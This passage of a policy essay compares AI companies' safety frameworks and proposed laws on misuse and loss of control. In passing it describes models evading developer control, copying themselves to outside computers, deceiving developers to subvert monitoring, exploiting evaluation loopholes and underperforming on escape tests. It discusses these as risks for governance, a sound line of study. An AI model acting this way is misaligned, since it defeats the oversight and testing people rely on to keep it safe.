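These scores cover the management of severe risks in general, not just misuse, and they rate what companies have written rather than what they do, so a company could raise its score by improving its documents without changing its practices. To find out whether an agreement had added anything, outside testers would need to attack each company's models in the same way before and after it signed. If the safeguards kept improving at their old rate, or didn't improve at all, the critics would be right. If the weakest signatories improved faster than before, and faster than similar companies that stayed out, the critics would probably be wrong. That result wouldn't settle the question, because a company that already plans to improve has more reason to sign.

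### What changes for the laggards

Supporters can argue that an agreement is worth having even if it only confirms what the leading companies already do, because attackers can go to the company with the weakest safeguards. To comply, that company might have to build a filter, hire testers and start checking customers. The claim that companies sign what they already do could then be true of most signatories but not of those whose safeguards most need to change.

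Critics answer that a company with weak safeguards usually has a reason for them, such as saving money, pleasing its customers or releasing models sooner. Because it can refuse to sign, they argue, it will insist on wording that lets it carry on as before. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' own frameworks already use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions such as pausing development. Several also measure their risk relative to competitors, which lets standards slip. If a careful company's rule contained enough of these phrases, a careless company could sign it without changing anything.

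This answer works well against vague promises but less well against agreements on particulars, such as the incompletely theorized agreements Sunstein recommends. If a filter has to withstand 40 hours of attack by outside testers, a company can't easily reinterpret the requirement. But a company whose filter would fail has more reason to stay out of the agreement.

The supporters' reply therefore depends on there being a penalty for staying out, or for signing and cheating. California has the beginnings of one in SB-53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. A company that wrote the common standard into its framework could be fined for breaking it. But Stelling and colleagues caution that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and $1 million is not much to a company that spends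 billions on computers. The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to commit to less in their frameworks.

### Whether it draws resources from loss of control

The claim about displacement assumes that work on misuse and work on loss of control draw on the same limited resources, which is mostly untrue of specialist staff. A virologist who decides which questions about pathogens a model should refuse can't easily switch to testing whether the model has hidden objectives, and most alignment researchers would be little help in judging whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.

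Other resources are easier to move between misuse and misalignment work, since both need computing power, software engineers, skilled testers and time before a release. If safety teams have six weeks to test a new model, a chief executive might let them spend five of them on weapons risks because a joint standard requires it. Security staff are a partial exception, since protecting a model's files from theft may also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

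Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks concentrate on familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks, while measures against loss of control "remain vastly underdeveloped" and often amount to open research questions. Critics would expect this pattern, but it would also appear if loss of control were simply a harder problem. Showing that a misuse agreement displaces alignment work would require comparing the share of staff and computing power that companies give to alignment before and after they sign. The critics' case would be stronger if that share fell at the signatories but not at similar companies outside the agreement, and weaker if alignment teams kept growing at the same rate.

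Political attention is easier to track, and the White House accord offers a rough test, though it was not limited to misuse. If the accord drew attention away from stricter measures, Congress should have lost interest in them after the companies signed on 29 September 2026. But the Senate was already stuck on AI legislation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in mid-September. John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for a bill to create an emergency "kill switch" for AI, which bears directly on loss of control, but the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

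On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". They published *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) on the day of the signing but before it took place, so the accord can't have caused the stall unless senators were already counting on it. Not everyone lost interest afterwards. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that on 1 October Mark Warner vowed to keep pushing his bill after a Republican objection had blocked it.

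Attention can also fade for reasons unrelated to misuse standards. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, August 2025) notes that the G7 group of rich democracies concentrated on prosperity and left the word "safety" out of a statement on AI. If governments stop discussing loss of control because they want economic growth, they would probably have stopped without an agreement on pathogens.

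### Whether it reassures people too much

The best evidence for the critics comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described voluntary promises by companies and asked again. The promises were either modest (packaging with 30% recycled content) or demanding (70%), and were made by either half the companies in the industry or all of them. Even fairly modest promises reduced all three groups' support for strict regulation, especially when the whole industry joined.

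The researchers then used simulations to estimate how often supporters of regulation would prevail. The estimate was 68% of cases if companies promised nothing, 16% if the whole industry made a modest promise, and 4% if it made a demanding one (Malhotra 2019). So a modest promise could give the companies about four-fifths of the political benefit of a demanding one. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

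This should worry anyone who wants every frontier developer to sign the same misuse standard, since industry-wide promises of that sort had the largest effect. But the experiments don't fully support the critics' claim, because the promise and the proposed law in them dealt with the same problem. The critics think a promise about terrorists would make people less worried about models escaping human control, which is a different problem. People may well treat both as "AI safety", but somebody would have to test that. The experiments also concerned plastic packaging, which frightens people less than extinction does, so the results may not carry over to AI.

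Other experiments found the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) studied how people react when companies adopt contested practices, such as selling eggs from cage-free hens. Announcing the practice could increase support for a law requiring it, though the effect depended on people's politics. One explanation is that a company's promise can alert people to a problem they hadn't thought needed a law. A joint statement by Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang that their products could help someone make a biological weapon might do the same.

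So far the American public doesn't seem reassured. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 22 September 2026, three-quarters of Americans thought that AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage, although the companies had been publishing safety frameworks for almost three years. The poll came out a week before the White House accord, so it can't measure the accord's effect. A pollster could measure that by telling half of a sample about the accord and then asking everyone whether Congress should regulate loss of control. If those who heard about the accord were less likely to say yes, the result would support the critics' case.

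Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. But he had promised earlier that day never to stifle the technology, so he didn't need the accord to persuade him not to. The congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the accord's independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the White House meeting seemed to show a government "listening to concerns" while keeping its view that regulation inhibits innovation, The News International reports. If she is right, the accord was more useful for reassuring voters than for reassuring politicians.

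Companies may also turn to self-regulation because public regulation has already failed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, modelled on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Once the authority exists, a senator who opposes a bill will be able to point to it, even though the companies don't seem to have planned it to head off regulation. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

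Companies that want a misuse agreement could make false reassurance less likely by stating in the text that the agreement does not cover loss of control, and that signing it is not evidence that a company has dealt with that risk. This statement would require almost no engineering work and lose them few, if any, customers. If a company refused to sign until the others removed it, critics would have good reason to suspect that the company wanted the false reassurance.

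## The case for standards that do not depend on beliefs about misalignment

A third position is that companies can share a standard for loss of control even while they disagree about how likely it is, because many safety rules don't depend on what anyone believes. A restaurant inspector who finds raw chicken at room temperature applies the same rule whether or not the cook worries about salmonella. Supporters of a misuse agreement would leave loss of control until later, and their critics suspect it would never be addressed, but both assume that companies must agree on the likelihood before they can share a standard.

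A standard could require developers to handle their models in certain ways, such as recording everything an agent does. It could also require them to run tests and publish the results, so that other people can judge the risk for themselves. If some companies refuse, a legislature can impose either kind of rule on them. Underdal's law doesn't apply to a statute, because a statute doesn't need every company's consent, although companies can still lobby the people who write it.

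### Rules about conduct

A conduct rule works best when an inspector can check it without a theory of models' goals. Suppose a standard required each developer to run untested agents on computers with no internet access, keep logs of the agents' actions for a year, and have two people approve any weakening of safeguards during a test. An inspector could examine the network, read the logs and ask for the two signatures, so Huang and Amodei would agree about whether a company had complied.

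The incidents of 2026 in which models entered real systems made it easier to defend standards that do not depend on beliefs about misalignment. In *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that long-standing security practices already exist for the problem, even if it feels new because AI is involved. Their point does not depend on a forecast about superintelligence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls on governments to make developers secure the systems they control. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue more broadly that rules can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

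But someone has to decide how strict the rules should be, and a company's willingness to accept a strict rule depends partly on how much danger it sees. Requiring two signatures is almost no burden, but halting training for three months whenever an agent escaped its test environment would be a heavy one.

### What a precaution is worth

Suppose that losing control of an AI system would cause a loss of $1 trillion, and that some measure removes a fifth of the risk. If the probability of the disaster is *p*, the measure prevents an average loss of *p* × 1/5 × $1 trillion, or *p* × $200 billion. The measure is worth taking if it costs less than that. If it costs $50 million, it is worth taking at any probability above 0.025%, or one in 4,000, but if it costs $5 billion, the probability must be above 2.5%.

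Suppose one company puts the risk at 5% and another puts it at 0.1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of fifty, but both are above 0.025%, so both companies should want the cheap measure. Only the first company should want the expensive one. Someone who puts the risk at exactly zero would reject both, but should accept the cheap one if he raised his estimate to just over 1 in 4,000.

These figures are for a company that bears the whole loss. A real company would bear much less, because bankruptcy limits what its owners can lose and most of the victims would be people outside the company. If it bears only 1%, either measure saves it *p* × $2 billion on average. The break-even probability for the cheap measure rises to 2.5%. The expensive measure is never worth its cost to the company, because it would save the company only $2 billion even if disaster were certain.

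| Company's estimate of the risk | Share of the loss it bears | Value of the measure to the company | Buys it at $50 million? | Buys it at $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | All | $200 million | Yes | No |
| 5% | 1% | $100 million | Yes | No |
| 0.1% | 1% | $2 million | No | No |

A worried company that bears 1% of the loss makes the same choices as a sceptical company that bears all of it, so an outsider who sees a company refuse the expensive measure can't tell whether it doubts the danger or expects others to bear most of the loss. Incentives can divide companies as much as beliefs do. Even if a scientific result convinced every sceptic, no company would buy the expensive measure if each bore only 1% of the loss.

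### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that everyone agrees the measure removes a fifth of the risk, but people who disagree about misalignment usually disagree about remedies too. Someone who expects a very capable model to evade containment might think that a $50 million containment system would remove only a hundredth of the risk, which would raise the break-even probability from 0.025% to 0.5%. The people most worried about misalignment can therefore see the least value in a cheap precaution.

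It also treats the cost as fixed, although a three-month delay costs a company far less if its competitors have to stop too. Some measures have other benefits, such as keeping out thieves, that a company might pay for even if it put the risk of losing control at zero.

The $1 trillion is the least realistic number. Nobody knows how to put a price on extinction, and a high enough price justifies almost any precaution at almost any probability. The probability is just as uncertain, so a company that has to produce a figure may choose one that supports what it already planned to do.

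American courts have used similar reasoning about negligence since 1947, when the judge Learned Hand wrote that people must take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Whether a step is reasonable depends on how likely the harm is, so a duty of care could bring the dispute about misalignment into court, while a rule that requires logs and two signatures would avoid that dispute.

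### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Its safety and security chapter lists four systemic risks that signatories with such models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

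A developer that thinks loss of control is far-fetched still has to analyse how it could happen, test its models for it, and state what level of risk it would accept. But the developer proposes that level itself, so its beliefs affect how strict the standard is.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies outside the scope of the safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models. xAI signed only that chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the law on transparency and copyright. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that Meta declined to sign.

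These choices don't match the divisions over misalignment. xAI accepted only the chapter that covers loss of control. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, objections a company could raise whatever it thought about misalignment.

Refusing to sign didn't exempt Meta from the law either. The Act applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, and companies that haven't signed must find their own way to show that they comply. Bertuzzi says signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

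### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, avoids the dispute through its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
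- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition does not mention hidden aims, so a model that copied itself onto outside computers because of a badly worded instruction would be evading control as much as one that had planned its escape. Large developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. All frontier developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which can include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring.

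The law's weak point is the word "foreseeable", because a company that thinks loss of control is impossible may not consider it a foreseeable risk. The law also leaves each company to write the framework it must follow.

Amendments made New York's RAISE Act more like SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law drops the ban. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315.

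*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. Legislators don't need the companies' consent, but the laws they pass can be close to what the companies would have accepted anyway.

### Proposals for a federal law

The main federal proposals already list loss of control beside biological weapons and cyberattacks. The debate over them is mostly about who may stop a dangerous model, and on what evidence. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 listed alignment as a concern and, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup*, would write the three states' approach into federal law. In July, Jay Obernolte and five other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which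 would require independent audits and incident reports. The duties would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

Anthropic (2026) proposed its own *Advanced AI Framework* in June. It would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Every six months they would publish an assessment of each risk. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted assessment and the company's most capable models would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed. Customers and regulators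 would therefore see a second opinion even if the company believed a risk was negligible.

Anthropic listed several options for stopping a dangerous model, including fines, bans on releasing further models, and limits on models already in use. It later gave a few congressional offices a much more cautious draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

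In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the draft would make it hard for the government to stop a model, because the Commerce Department would have to win its case in a federal court that owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the toughest in its own proposal. Yet Hashim thinks the draft handles containment failures and automated research better than the FRONTIER Act does, and so covers more of the ways people could lose control of a model.

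After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the draft bill's language on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November that is not yet a bill, would give the main decisions to the government. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards required at each level. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and have full access to their models.

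The proposal compares its hazard levels to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. The comparison is imperfect, because microbiologists can often measure how a pathogen spreads and how many people it kills, but nobody has similar measurements of how likely a model is to escape. Agencies could still grade models by ability, such as whether a model can break out of a test environment when told to try.

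### Compliance on paper

A company that doubts the risk of misalignment may obey a disclosure rule without becoming any safer, because it can run the required test quickly, write a long report and change nothing. Testers who expect to find nothing may also not look very hard. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

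Penalties can partly solve this problem, because a company can take a fine seriously whatever it believes about misalignment. A company that puts the risk at 0.1% and bears 1% of the loss values the $50 million measure at only $2 million, so it needs another $48 million in incentives to adopt it. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be at least $96 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low, but Anthropic's June proposal would have fines grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

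Fines work only if somebody can recognize a violation, and a missing log is much easier to spot than a half-hearted test. Outside evaluators could judge the tests, provided the company can't pick the most lenient evaluator. Under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects they would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". It would be better for the government to rate evaluators and assign the good ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases, as the June proposal suggested.

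ARI (2026) would set minimum federal standards for the quality of each framework. This would make it harder for developers to comply in name only, but officials would have to decide what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, which they also disagree about.

### Failures that cannot be undone

A rule that gives a company 15 days to report an incident works only if someone can still report it. Safety rules in other industries often improve after accidents, but if people permanently lost control of an AI system, they would have no chance to improve the rules.

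Supporters can reply that conduct rules can apply before any harm occurs. Containment and shutdown rules do, and conditions on training could too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed gaps to fill, including controls on training and internal use, a power to stop, and stronger safeguards for releases that can't be reversed.

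Smaller failures may come first, as they did in 2026, and a duty to report and investigate them would give companies and governments some warning. But a model that was good at hiding its aims might cause a large failure without causing smaller ones first.

The cost of acting early is another difficulty. Writing a safety document is cheap, so a company that puts the risk at 0.1% might well agree to it. The same company would probably fight having to abandon a training run because of findings in the document, since that could cost billions. The threshold in Anthropic's October draft would help the company, because the government would have to convince a court that an unprecedented disaster was both foreseeable and imminent.

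### Immature tests

A rule that requires tests for misalignment is only as reliable as the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A company might then pass an official test and treat the result as proof of safety. Bengio and colleagues also describe a wider "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait.

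A standard could allow for this by requiring developers to publish how they tested and what they couldn't rule out, without setting a pass mark. OpenAI similarly treats safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, as a goal to work towards, and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is also holding back from mandates. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a plan to develop good practice with companies first, which could later inform formal standards.

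Engineers can also test the barriers around a model instead of its intentions, by telling a capable model to break out of its test environment. If it gets out, the barrier is too weak, whatever the model would have done without the instruction. Failure to escape is weaker evidence that the barrier works, because the model may not have tried its hardest.

As tests improve, someone must be able to change the rules. Anthropic's June proposal would have an agency keep the guidance up to date and review at least once a year which developers the law covers. Its October draft, according to Hashim, would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override the state laws, so only Congress could then make the rules stricter, and Congress has not yet passed any such rules.

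## Whether developers really agree about biological, chemical and cyber misuse

Supporters of a misuse agreement and their critics both assume that AI companies already agree about misuse. Comparing the companies' safety frameworks is one way to check this, because each company chose which risks to cover, wrote its own thresholds and decided what to do when a model reached one. If the companies agree, two of them testing the same model should usually make the same decision about it.

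Most large developers rewrote their frameworks between February and July 2026, so comparisons from 2025 are partly out of date. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* from 7 April, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from 17 April. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May, but OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. xAI (2026) issued its current framework at the end of June, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that tests AI models, covers Amazon's and Nvidia's frameworks as of December 2025.

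### Which risks the frameworks cover

| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a catastrophic weapon, or can replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team | No threshold | Model could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier; separate threshold for automated research |
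| OpenAI, May 2026 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with known weapons; help for experts with new ones | Lets small organizations scale up attacks; at the top tier, breaks into many hardened critical systems unaided | Expert-level work combined with reliable evasion of detection |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 2025 wording: helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Ability that brings a heightened risk of severe harm | Misalignment levels |
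| Meta, April 2026 | Small groups with low or moderate skill succeed at complex laboratory work; skilled groups make high-impact agents | Break-ins, discovery of unknown flaws, or mass scams at far lower cost than without frontier AI | People can no longer test models reliably before release, or monitor them in use |
| xAI, June 2026 | Covered; the 2025 limit was an attack causing over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Covered; same 2025 limit | Covered; no limit in 2025 |
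| Microsoft, February 2026 | 2025 wording: "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person with a known weapon, or to an expert with a new one | Separate threshold | Separate thresholds for advanced autonomy and loss of control |
| Amazon, December 2025, from METR | Model can guide malicious actors towards a weapon | Offensive operations that threaten public safety | Automated AI research only |
| Nvidia, December 2025, from METR | Listed as a risk, without a capability threshold | Listed as a risk, without a capability threshold | Not listed, though a model's autonomy affects its risk category |

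All eight companies cover biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyberattacks that other companies could match, although its 2025 version covered cyber operations. California's law covers some cyberattacks, and Anthropic leaves its legal duties to separate documents, so the omission doesn't show that the company is no longer concerned about cyber misuse.

Almost as many companies cover loss of control, supposedly the disputed subject, as cover cyberattacks. Six of the eight do, and Amazon covers automated AI research, which could lead to it. The wording is often tentative, though. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, and Google DeepMind called its misalignment levels exploratory in 2025.

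Some smaller developers disagree even about which kinds of misuse belong in a framework. METR's comparison lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code for the Canadian company Cohere, but no weapons of mass destruction. Stelling and colleagues found that Cohere had explicitly excluded radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that replicate themselves. The company argued that studies of these dangers were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Cohere thus made the same objection, about the quality of the evidence, to covering a kind of misuse and a kind of loss of control.

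The larger companies are also unsure about nuclear weapons. Meta lists nuclear and radiological risks as emerging, because it thinks an attacker's main difficulty is getting the materials. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The Frontier Model Forum's consensus on "weapons of mass destruction" is therefore mostly about biological and chemical weapons. METR found that the most common subjects in the frameworks were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Automated AI research is narrower than the "advanced autonomous behaviour" on the forum's list.

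### Whose ability counts

A model can help beginners much more than experts, so a company has to decide whose progress to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI start with people who have basic technical training, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, starts lower, with someone who has "only introductory biology experience". Google DeepMind's 2025 wording refers to an attacker's resources rather than education, so it might not cover a biology student with a rich backer, who would clearly count for Anthropic.

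Microsoft sets different levels depending on the skill of the person a model helps. In its 2025 wording, a model reaches the high level if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with a science education, and the critical level if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill. Anthropic has no separate level for people with less skill.

The companies differ more about experts. Anthropic's higher biological threshold in 2025 concerned "moderately resourced state programs". In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new weapons, which now concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses it if the team could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. OpenAI's top tier has no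 such minimum level of harm, and a model can also reach it by using laboratory equipment to produce a dangerous agent from start to finish, without any human skill.

Suppose a model saves experienced virologists several months in producing a known and very dangerous pathogen, but doesn't help students. OpenAI would probably put it in the lowest tier, which includes models that lower barriers for experts. Under Microsoft's 2025 wording it would be medium risk, because it gives "some assistance" to an existing expert. At Meta it could be high risk, because one of Meta's scenarios is a skilled, well-funded group scaling up production of a high-impact agent. Meta would then have to show that its safeguards work before releasing the model, while OpenAI might not need any special safeguards.

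### What the model is compared with

Uplift also depends on what people could have done without the model. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In 2025, Google DeepMind's baseline was a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic compares a team using the model with one that has only the best AI of 2023, but it names no year in its threshold for known weapons.

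Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 out of 100 students could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 12 could with the chatbots already on the market, and 14 could with a new model. The new model helps 12 more students succeed than the 2021 tools did, but only 2 more than existing chatbots. A company using the 2021 baseline would probably add safeguards, while one comparing its model with competitors might see no need, even though both got the same result from the same test.

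In April 2026, Meta changed the baseline it uses to select risks. Meta (2025) had counted an outcome only if nobody could bring it about with "existing tools and resources", which on a natural reading included other companies' models. The current version excludes general-purpose AI from these tools. But Meta's glossary still defines an uplift study as one whose control group can use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Meta could therefore select a risk using one baseline and measure it using another.

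### How much harm counts

In 2025, the companies' thresholds for severe harm differed by a factor of a hundred or more in financial damage. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's limit as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set the threshold at thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic still uses "catastrophic" for risks such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, and deliberately avoids the definitions in statutes. An attack that killed 500 people would have exceeded xAI's limit but not OpenAI's, and would have been far less severe than the events Anthropic's policy mainly covers.

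None of these figures comes with a probability. A company that refuses to accept 100 deaths must also decide whether it refuses a one-in-ten chance of them or even a one-in-a-million chance.

xAI's numbers have also been unstable. The draft that xAI (2025) published in February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July the company released its model Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The following month, the final framework came out without them, Stelling and colleagues report. In this version, xAI (2025) still promised "quantitative thresholds", but the limit of 100 deaths measures the harm from an attack, which no test of a model can observe directly. In December, xAI (2025) replaced that framework with one written to comply with California's law. The June 2026 version follows the EU's code as well.

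The law has brought developers' definitions closer together, after more than two years of published frameworks in which they had not voluntarily agreed on a common number. In December 2025, xAI added California's definition of catastrophic risk to its scope. That definition starts at just over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI used nearly the same figures in its May 2026 framework. OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm, one with a high threshold that it chose and one with a lower threshold that follows the law.

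### What happens at a threshold

All 12 companies in METR's comparison promised safeguards on the models they released, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development. Amazon and xAI were among those with no conditions for halting development. Amazon promised "appropriate safeguards". Stelling and colleagues quote xAI as saying it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable", which does not oblige the company to act.

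OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards before release for models at its high level, and during development too for models at its critical level. Google DeepMind used a single critical level for most risks until April 2026, when it introduced "tracked capability levels" in an addition to an earlier post (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels require an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks, to protect models against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

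Meta's April 2026 framework has more precise rules for biological refusals. It gives the example of BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon. Meta would normally require a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of tricks to get past the refusals. It may set higher thresholds for more dangerous models. The usual standard is lenient, since a model could meet it while answering unsafely up to 20% of the time, or up to 60% when testers use the tricks. But outsiders can see how lenient it is, whereas they can't tell whether Amazon's "appropriate safeguards" would block more or less.

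### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure such differences systematically. They divided their 65 criteria into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), making 780 scores in all. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored the first three parts and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

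Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI and Nvidia 16% each. The researchers disclosed that their organization, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework. The ranking also depends on what is being measured. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%.

Every company scored below 25% on stating its risk tolerance, meaning how much harm it will accept and how likely that harm may be. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and hardly any explained how they chose it. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can only infer what a company finds acceptable from what it releases.

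The frameworks contained more about preventing misuse than about preventing loss of control. On safeguards against misuse, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 40%, and the others scored between 10% and 30%. On processes for showing that a model won't escape control, OpenAI scored highest with 30%, nine companies scored 10% or less, and the median was 6%. This fits the belief that companies find misuse easier to agree on. But the best misuse score was still under half, and no company scored more than 10% for setting measurable standards for its safeguards.

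The scores are out of date for some companies. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the first version of Meta's framework. Meta's refusal percentages are the kind of measurable standard they found missing, so Meta would presumably score higher on that criterion now.

### How strong the evidence is

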